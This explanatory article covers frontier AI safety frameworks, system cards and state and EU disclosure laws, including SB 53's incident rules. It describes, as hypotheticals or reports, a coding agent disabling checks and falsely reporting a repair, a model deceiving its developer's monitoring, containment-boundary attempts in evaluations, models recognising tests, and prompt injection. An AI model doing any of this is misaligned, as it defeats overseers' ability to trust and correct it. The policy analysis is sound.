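# Mandatory publication of safety frameworks and system cards by advanced AI developers

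## What safety frameworks and system cards are

A safety framework is an AI developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. These risks are help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a particular model, describing the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards it applied. Both documents concern frontier models, which US state laws define as general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

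A handful of companies began publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a framework, and people who agree that the risks are serious still disagree about whether such a law is wise. California's statute uses the term "frontier AI framework", while Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used "secure development framework" when it proposed a federal law in 2025. Some developers call a system card a model card.

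### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a standing set of rules that applies to models that do not exist yet. Its capability thresholds describe abilities that would call for more caution if a model gained them, and tests establish whether a given model has them. Reaching each threshold triggers safeguards, and a section on governance names the people who decide whether the evidence is good enough to go ahead.

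Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. In the table, "ASL-3" (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's name for a set of protections it designed under earlier versions of the policy.

| Threshold | Capability that meets it | What Anthropic plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | Significant help to people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, in making and using weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections: classifiers that screen for dangerous content, access controls, simulated attacks, rewards for finding flaws, and security controls |
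| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Functional substitution for scarce specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit | Apply protections at least as strong to a wider set of uses; give policymakers recommendations for early detection |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Enough access, autonomy and capacity for subterfuge to make sabotage plausible, where the sabotage would raise the odds of a later global catastrophe | Report on capabilities, tendencies, monitoring and the overall level of risk |
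| Automated research in key domains | Replacement of all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress for which automation is a plausible cause | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, assess alignment systematically, obtain outside review |

The doubling in the last row means that one year must bring as much progress as two years would have brought at the old pace. For example, if computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, the combined gain is ninefold. A doubled year must then bring an 81-fold gain, the same as two ordinary years compounded.

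The policy is much looser about tests. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a model has passed a threshold, so it asks instead for "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the argument is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the Trust must themselves approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other developers' models already pose similar risks.

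How strictly a framework binds its developer can change from one version to the next. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed a threshold only after putting the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, separated what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Anthropic still promises that, if it has clear evidence that no competitor is close to a model that meets the automated-research threshold, it will delay its own work as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

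Because of California's law, Anthropic now keeps two frameworks. Its Frontier Compliance Framework is written to satisfy the law, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may go beyond the law or differ from it. A company can therefore revise the policy that its staff and critics discuss most without changing the one it files for legal purposes.

### System cards

A system card describes one model at one point in time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a model released on 22 September, covers tests of dangerous capabilities, hacking skill, how the model handles harmful requests, and how it behaves as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools and little supervision. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), reports the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit that runs thousands of simulated scenarios. However,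 in tests without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious security requests at the lowest rate of the models compared.

Outside organisations may contribute a passage to a system card. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and examined whether the model would greatly accelerate Anthropic's own research. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to review and edit it, and METR approved the final text that went into the card. METR stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. An outside test in a system card is therefore not equivalent to an independent audit, in which an outside body examines whether a developer does what its framework and the law require. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards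 for autonomous AI* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that current tests cannot identify every potential failure before release.

Safeguards can also change after a system card is published, and a card written at launch cannot record those changes. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) tracks how models from ten developers respond to a fixed set of biology prompts, some hazardous and some harmless. Most results were flat over a month of testing, but one Anthropic model's score for answering harmless prompts rose from about 37% to 57% in early November.

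Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its released models and some that it uses only internally. In the report, Anthropic must explain whether, and why, the benefits justify the risks. A system card can refer to the latest Risk Report instead of repeating an argument that has not changed.

### How a threshold becomes a finding

Biological and chemical weapons are the clearest example of how a developer applies a framework's rule to reach a finding in a system card. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for capabilities relating to non-novel weapons and CB-2 for those relating to novel ones. The first two rows of the table cover these two categories. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

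Anthropic assessed Opus 5.5 against CB-2 by comparing it with Claude Mythos 5.1, the less restricted of the two configurations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September. Anthropic had found weaknesses in Mythos 5.1 that it considered disqualifying for CB-2. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the tests and did not improve on several of those weaknesses. Anthropic concluded that these failures limit the model's ability to substitute for scarce human expertise, which is the ability the CB-2 threshold concerns.

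Opus 5.5 has the same "expanded" biological safeguards as two earlier models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The framework calls for protection over a wider set of uses only in its row on novel weapons, so Anthropic seems to have given Opus 5.5 something close to CB-2 protection even though it places the model below CB-2. Help Net Security reported that organisations whose biological research is impeded by the safeguards can apply to a verification programme.

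How much a negative finding tells us depends on its threshold, and Anthropic changed this threshold four months before the card appeared. Anthropic (2026) said in version 3.3 of the policy that the change was meant to track the threat of concern better. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, called it a weakening. The old wording covered any model that could significantly help threat actors in general, while the new wording covers only models that could substitute for world-leading specialists. The objection is logically sound, since a model could give significant help without replacing a specialist. Whether the narrower test is also better depends on whether a lack of such expertise is what keeps a well-funded group from developing a new pathogen. Anthropic's stated reasons for its finding on Opus 5.5 address the new wording and don't establish what the finding would have been under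 the old one.

Anthropic similarly assesses its model against the threshold for automated research and reports what it finds. It says that Opus 5.5 is still far from being able to replace the company's researchers and engineers, and that internal measures do not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development that the company could attribute to AI.

### Misalignment and misalignment incidents

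The remaining threshold concerns misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or acts in ways that its developer or user did not intend and would reject. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a person intends the harm and uses the model to cause it. Anthropic drew this distinction in a report on the risk of sabotage by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The report covered harm caused largely by the model's own actions and excluded cases in which people's deliberate wrongdoing plays a central part. Misalignment also differs from ordinary error, in which a model pursues the task it was given but gets it wrong.

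A user might ask a programming agent to repair a faulty payment system. If the agent misreads the code and makes the fault worse, that is an error. If the user instead asks it to divert payments to a private account and it complies, that is misuse. If it cannot find the fault, switches off the checks that detect it and reports that the system is repaired, that is misalignment. Some cases are harder to classify. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page that an agent reads (prompt injection), and the agent may then do something that neither its user nor its developer wanted. This is mainly misuse, because a person intends the harm.

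A misalignment incident is an event, outside a staged test of misbehaviour, in which an AI system knowingly goes beyond what it was authorised to do or deceives the people responsible for it. A system acts knowingly, whether or not it is conscious, if the relevant limit or fact was in its instructions or recorded reasoning and it acted against it. The agent that reports a false repair has caused an incident if the payment system is real. If researchers built the situation to see what the agent would do, its behaviour is evidence about misalignment but not an incident.

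In an evaluation of attempts to cross containment boundaries, Opus 5.5 tried to get around its assigned limits about 85% less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic, as reported by Help Net Security, every attempt was of low severity and the model reported each one itself. Those attempts do not count as misalignment incidents, even if they reveal something about how the model would behave elsewhere.

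The card's overall judgement on misalignment relies on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which argues by elimination. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the misalignment it knows of is likely to do little harm, and that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour. It then argues that monitoring and other barriers would probably stop much of what remains. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would make good behaviour in tests weaker evidence. The Opus 5.5 card concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low". Anthropic's February sabotage report on Opus 4.6 had put the risk at "very low but not negligible".

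### From voluntary promises to law, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI published a system card with its GPT-4 model in March 2023. That July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). The companies promised, among other things, to test their models before release and to report publicly on what the models could and could not do. Anthropic released the first safety framework, version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. OpenAI issued its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind issued its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

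Governments then tried to spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks setting thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Nobody could enforce these promises.

California's legislature went further that summer with SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and publish safety protocols. It would also have required them to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down and submit to outside audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings. He asked a group of academics for advice, and their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* of June 2025 recommended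 greater transparency.

In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law requires developers to publish and report information but does not prescribe how safe a model must be. It kept the vetoed bill's publication duties and dropped its general duty of care. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and said it made mandatory what responsible developers already did.

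### Three positions

Supporters of compulsory publication want the law to require developers to publish how they manage severe risks and what their tests found, because a company can withdraw a voluntary promise when keeping it becomes expensive. Defenders of voluntary publication answer that a legal duty would add cost and lock in methods that are still immature, for little gain in safety. A third camp thinks publication is not enough, whether voluntary or mandatory, because the developer still decides how much risk is acceptable.

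People disagree about the danger, particularly whether misalignment incidents will become more frequent or more serious as models grow more capable. They also disagree about how reliable the published documents are, which matters because a duty to publish does little good if outsiders cannot rely on them. The remaining disagreements are about what mandatory publication has changed in other industries, and whether industries that write and enforce their own rules have done any better.

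## What the disclosure laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027, and both copy most of California's wording. The European Union's AI Act is older and works differently. CSIS, a Washington research institute, compared nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes in *Toward a Federal Framework* and found four duties in all of them: to write a safety framework, to publish it (often with redactions), to assess a model's risks and to reduce them.

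### Whom California's law covers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in a public database of AI legislation, sets out duties for frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model, or who has begun training a model and intends to use enough computing power for it to qualify. The total includes computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can qualify after its original training run. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

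SB 53 requires every frontier developer to publish basic facts about a model when releasing it, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments and tell the state about internal use. The penalty clause covers only large developers too, so a smaller company that trains a frontier model faces no civil penalty under SB 53 for ignoring the duties that apply to it.

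The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits what the documents have to discuss. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
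- carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can already find in much the same form elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The harm must also come from a "single incident", so ten thousand separate frauds of $200,000 each, which would cost $2 billion in total, would meet the definition only if they formed one incident.

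### The ten subjects of a framework

A large frontier developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

1. using national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices;
2. setting and testing the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk;
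3. applying safeguards in response to those tests;
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company;
5. using outside parties to assess risks and safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a changed model needs a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that a model learns in training) from theft or tampering;
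8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. governing the company so that staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 lists the topics a safety framework must cover but lets the developer decide how to address them. The developer sets its own risk thresholds and decides what safeguards they trigger. It must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the law does not require it to hire an outside assessor.

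A developer must comply with the framework it publishes, so its choices about what to write have legal force. If a company writes that it will test whether each model can help with biological weapons before release, and then skips the test for one model, it has broken California law, even though no statute required that test. If it had written only that it would "consider" testing, skipping the test would not have broken the law. A developer can therefore reduce its legal exposure by writing a vague framework, although anyone can read and criticise it.

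Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. A company that makes a material change must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. The wording seems to allow a company to loosen a rule and explain the change up to a month later. The penalty for non-compliance applies to the framework that a company publishes under the law, so it matters that Anthropic keeps its legal framework separate from its voluntary policy.

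### The transparency report

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The basic report, which would fit on a page, has seven items: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use.

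SB 53 also requires a large frontier developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer can put all of this in a system card, and most of the companies that already publish system cards will need to change little. The law encourages but does not require developers to match or exceed industry best practice. It does not specify how long a summary must be, which tests it must cover, or how much of the method it must explain.

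The law also does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer explains in its framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report. If a company weakens a safeguard after launch, its own test partly determines whether the public receives a new report.

### Models that a company uses but does not release

Developers often use a new model internally before releasing it, for example to write software or help with research on the next model. A misaligned model could do harm during this period, since it may have access to the company's code, computers and security systems. SB 53 treats this period differently from a release.

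A developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A company's own employees are not third parties. Giving outsiders access mainly so that they can develop or evaluate the model does not count as deployment either, so a developer can let an organisation such as METR test a model for weeks without having to publish the report. Selling access to even a few customers does count, because they are third parties using the model.

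A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster-management agency, a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use of its models. It must do so every three months unless it notifies the office in writing of another reasonable schedule. The office must restrict access to staff who need to know the contents, and the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

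The word "any" leaves a gap, because a developer that has made no assessment has nothing to summarise under this clause. The obligation to make one comes from the developer's own framework, which must describe how it assesses and manages the risks of internal use. The developer must then follow that framework. How much the state learns about an unreleased model therefore depends on how often and how thoroughly the developer has promised to examine it.

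### Critical safety incidents

SB 53 lists four kinds of event that a frontier developer must report to the Office of Emergency Services:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
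- a model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception category covers events that have not yet harmed anyone. A company need not report deception in an evaluation "designed to elicit" it, but deception during a test of something else, such as programming skill, could still qualify.

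This category is much narrower than the earlier definition of a misalignment incident. The agent that switches off a payment system's checks and reports a false repair has deceived its user, but it has not subverted its developer's monitoring and has probably not raised the risk of a catastrophe, so California does not require a report. If a foreign intelligence service stole a model's weights, the theft would also fall outside the weights category until somebody was hurt, even though the thieves could use the model without its developer's safeguards.

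The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to the state includes the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also submit reports.

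These reports are also exempt from the public records law. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary of them each year. The summary may include the number of deceptive models reported, for example, but it will not name the developers. Because there are so few frontier developers, the office may have to omit much of the detail to keep them anonymous.

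The state can also get information from the companies' own staff. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to punish certain employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. This protection covers employees whose job includes managing the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. This part of the law defines an incident slightly more broadly, so unauthorised access to a model's weights counts even if it causes only loss of property.

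### Redactions, false statements and penalties

SB 53 allows a developer to redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those same concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. It does not have to send the full version to the state routinely, so nobody outside the company regularly checks whether redactions were necessary.

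The law also bars every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bars large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban is tied to a particular document, so a misleading claim in an interview or launch announcement could break the law, just as one in a system card could.

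There is an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that had good reason to trust its tests can publish a reassuring result without breaking the law, even if it later turns out that the tests missed a dangerous ability. An executive who sincerely believed a statement but ignored the company's own contrary test results would have trouble showing that the statement was reasonable.

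A large developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Violations include failing to publish or send a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue. The act has no rule for counting violations, so it is unclear, for example, whether a report 60 days late is one violation or 60.

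In November 2026 The Paypers, a financial news site, described SB 53 as in force with its 15-day limit unchanged. The law does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer".

### What New York changes

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and, on 27 March 2026, signed an amendment that replaced most of its text, according to Mondaq, a publisher of legal briefings. The final wording, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses California's definitions of catastrophic risk and critical safety incident and covers the same ten subjects as California's law. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, which may give the state more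 room to object to a vague framework.

The most visible difference is the deadline for reporting incidents. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so the period can begin before the developer finishes its internal investigation. The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also applies. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), an urgent notice to the police does not replace the 72-hour report under state guidance.

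New York has also created a dedicated regulator, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), within its Department of Financial Services. DIGIT can write rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could expand its disclosure duties without a new statute. California gave its emergency office a much smaller power, to accept equivalent federal standards for incident reports. Developers need DIGIT's agreement to send their internal-use summaries on a schedule other than quarterly, whereas in California they need only notify the state.

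Large developers must register by filing a disclosure statement, which they renew every two years or when the facts change. The statement lists the company's names, addresses and contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. If a developer fails to file, DIGIT can, after notice and a hearing, charge it $1,000 for each day without a filing, plus any unpaid share of the office's running costs. Other violations carry penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

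New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, with a deadline of 1 January 2027. The state's oversight office, DIGIT, is very new. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before the law takes effect. A new research centre at Binghamton University will help DIGIT by independently evaluating AI systems and reviewing companies' frameworks. The state's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

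The RAISE Act omits the whistleblower protections in the California and Illinois laws. It also applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A model built and used only by engineers in San Francisco might fall outside the Act until its release.

### What Illinois changes

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Legal commentaries differ on its timetable. National Law Review wrote that many of the substantive duties begin in 2028. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the signing, said that transparency reporting would also start in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gave a 2028 start only for the framework and the audits.

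The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* appears to delay only some of its requirements until 2028. The clauses on publishing a framework and hiring an independent auditor every year set a date of 1 January 2028. The clauses on transparency reports, internal-use summaries and incident reports set no later date, which suggests that they apply when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. However, a large developer's transparency report must summarise the assessments it made under its framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until a year later. This conflict may matter little in practice, because California already requires the same companies to have a framework.

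Illinois otherwise follows New York closely, with the same 72-hour limit and penalties and a disclosure statement due from 1 January 2027, although Illinois requires developers to renew the statement every year. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General. Illinois also requires large developers to provide their risk assessment summaries in a machine-readable format, which would make it easier for researchers to compare companies.

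### The European Union

The EU applies its strictest duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also add smaller models. As CSIS noted, the EU covers more kinds of harm than the American laws do, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

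The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The details are in a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. A company that does not sign must show compliance by other means.

Under the Code, signatories give most of the information to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They submit their safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the EU market, a report on its risks, tests and safeguards. They publish summaries of these documents only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. The Act separately requires a public summary of the training data, but that summary does not cover dangerous capabilities. European regulators therefore receive a fuller account than California's do, although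 the public has a firmer right to a summary of the risk assessment under California law.

Under the Code, developers have two days to file a first incident report for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Developers may therefore have to report stolen model weights in Europe even if no one has been injured.

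The Act's preamble exempts a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. However, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets or will meet the computing threshold, so the Commission may know about a model well before its release.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
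|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027; registration open | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | In force; power to fine since August 2026 |
| Safety framework | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public from 2028, with redactions | AI Office receives it; public summary where necessary |
| Report on a released model | Public | Public | Public, with machine-readable summaries | AI Office receives it; public summary where necessary |
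| Internal-use summaries | Confidential, every three months by default | Confidential, quarterly unless DIGIT agrees otherwise | Confidential, quarterly unless the agency agrees otherwise | No equivalent summary |
| Ordinary incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

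### One model from internal use to release

A hypothetical developer has $20 billion of annual revenue and staff in all three states. On 1 February 2027, its engineers begin to use a new frontier model in their own work, and the company sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter. On 20 April, the company discovers that the model has been deceiving its monitoring system, outside any test and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. On 1 June, it releases the model to customers in the United States and Europe.

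| Date in 2027 | What the company publishes | What it files |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February | Its safety framework, which covers its frontier models in general | Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois |
| 1 February: internal use begins | Nothing about this model | Nothing in the three states on account of this step alone |
| 31 March | Nothing | Summaries of its internal-use risk assessments to the three state agencies |
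| 20 April: it discovers the deception | Nothing | Incident reports to New York and Illinois by 23 April and to California by 5 May |
| 1 June: release | A transparency report, which can be part of the system card | A model report to the EU's AI Office, if the company signed the Code |
| 30 June | Nothing further | The next internal-use summaries |

For four months, California does not require the company to tell the public that the model exists. The company must publish a transparency report only if it deploys the model, which means making it available to a third party, and until 1 June only its own staff use it. If the company decided in May to use the model only for its own research, it would never have to publish a transparency report, however capable the model was. The state would still receive confidential summaries.

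Even what the state sees depends on the filing schedule. With quarterly filing, at least one filing date falls within any four-month period. If the company had told California that it would report every six months, and the state had accepted that as reasonable, the whole period of internal use could have passed between two filings. New York and Illinois can prevent this by refusing to agree to the longer interval.

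The public would learn of the April incident slowly. California would include it, without naming the company, in an annual report due after the end of the year. In its June transparency report, the company must summarise its risk assessments and their results, so the report might mention the deception if those assessments covered it. SB 53 does not explicitly require a transparency report to list earlier incidents.

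Suppose the company releases the model on 1 June and publishes no transparency report. If California treats this as one violation, the most it can recover is $1 million, or 0.005% of the company's $20 billion annual revenue. New York and Illinois could each add another $1 million for a first violation.

The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches of its duties on advanced AI models. For a company with $20 billion in annual sales, that is $600 million, or about 11 days of sales. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so the state would have to prove 600 separate violations and impose the full fine for each to reach the same amount. The two laws punish different failures, and regulators might never impose either maximum. If publishing on time delayed a profitable launch by even a day, the company would lose far more in sales than California could fine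 it for one missing report. That loss would be about $55 million if the whole business depended on the launch.

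## The case for compulsory publication

Supporters of disclosure laws argued that outsiders cannot judge the dangers of a frontier model without information that only its developer has, and that a developer who publishes by choice can stop when it has bad news to report. They also wanted lawmakers to learn more about the risks before writing stricter rules. A $1 million fine will not deter a company with $20 billion of annual revenue, but their case did not depend on large fines.

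### Anthropic's proposal of July 2025

Twelve weeks before Governor Newsom signed SB 53, Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) set out a disclosure law that Congress, a state or an international body could adopt. A developer covered by the law would have to do four things:

- write a "secure development framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and harms from misaligned models acting autonomously;
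- publish the framework on its website, with reasonable redactions, and certify that it is complying;
- publish a system card when it deploys a model, summarising the tests, results and safeguards, and update the card if it substantially revises the model;
- tell the truth about whether it follows its framework, since lying about this would be illegal.

Anthropic's proposal was narrower than the law California passed. It did not require every framework to cover cyberattacks, and it did not require developers to report incidents or tell the government about models they were using internally.

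Anthropic wanted to cover only the largest developers and asked start-ups where to set the threshold. Its examples were annual revenue of about $100 million, or annual spending of about $1 billion on research and development or on capital. The spending test would cover companies that California's SB 53 misses, such as an independent laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained a frontier model but sold nothing. That laboratory would not have to publish a safety framework under SB 53, which measures company size only by revenue.

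*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives a more general reason to look at the company as well as the model. Powerful AI systems now combine several models with other software, and their abilities depend increasingly on that software and on the computing power used to run them. A threshold based on the computing power used to train one model may therefore go out of date quickly. SB 53 tests both the company and the model, so a company that falls below either threshold is exempt from the framework duty.

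Anthropic's main argument for compulsory publication was that it would stop developers from withdrawing their disclosures as models became more powerful. Such a law does keep the documents public, but a developer in California may still loosen their contents if it publishes a justification. The law would also have changed little for Anthropic, which already published both documents, while binding rivals who published less. Axios described transparency as a "light-touch" approach that might suit a Trump administration with no interest in strict rules. Anthropic called the proposal a first step and has since asked for more.

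### "Trust but verify"

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom consulted academics who called their approach "trust but verify". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers should use developers' expertise, because developers know the most about their models' capabilities and risks, but shouldn't have to take a company's word for its conclusions. The report therefore calls for developers to publish their safety practices and test results, and for legal protection for independent researchers and whistleblowers who check them.

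*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy institute, applied the same idea to SB 53 a year after the law passed. On the group's account, the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. The group expects that, as capabilities improve, incidents of models gaining unauthorised access to computer systems will become more frequent and more serious.

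Both reports describe an "evidence dilemma": lawmakers who act before they understand a risk may entrench ineffective rules, but if they wait for proof, the harm may happen first. Bommasani and colleagues illustrate the danger of waiting with the early internet, whose designers built it for a small group of users who trusted each other. Researchers warned about its security long before 1988, when a graduate student's self-copying program infected 5–10% of connected machines within a day. By the time the internet became commercial, its weaknesses were part of a design that was hard to change.

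Disclosure is meant to offer a way out of the dilemma by producing evidence while the bigger decisions remain open. It costs companies relatively little, because they already produce much of the information for their own use. If system cards showed that new models gave no more help with biological weapons than a search engine does, lawmakers could leave the matter alone. If they showed that models from several companies were rapidly getting better at helping with such weapons, lawmakers would have grounds for a stricter law and some idea of what it should cover. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) calls SB 53 a blueprint for transparency measures that generate evidence.

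It is too early to say whether this plan is working. In February 2026 Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the same of the law as a whole, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). On 18 November Newsom released recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards. That looks like the second stage of the plan. However, Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) linked the announcement to dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems, and mentioned no evidence from the documents SB 53 requires.

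Supporters also argue that detailed safety rules would soon be obsolete. Anthropic said in 2025 that methods of evaluating models go out of date within months. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

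Anthropic has changed its threshold for novel biological weapons. If a statute had fixed the old wording, only a legislature could have changed it, even if it tracked the danger poorly. But a critic who thinks the change weakened the policy would see that constraint as an argument for a statute.

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the White House and later joined OpenAI, observed in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* in early 2026 that the public was relying mostly on faith in the companies as they began to automate AI research. He still opposed safety standards at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design good ones. In *What Should Be Done*, also in Hyperdimensional, he wrote that some officials had been wrong to treat state transparency laws as a bigger threat than catastrophic risk from AI.

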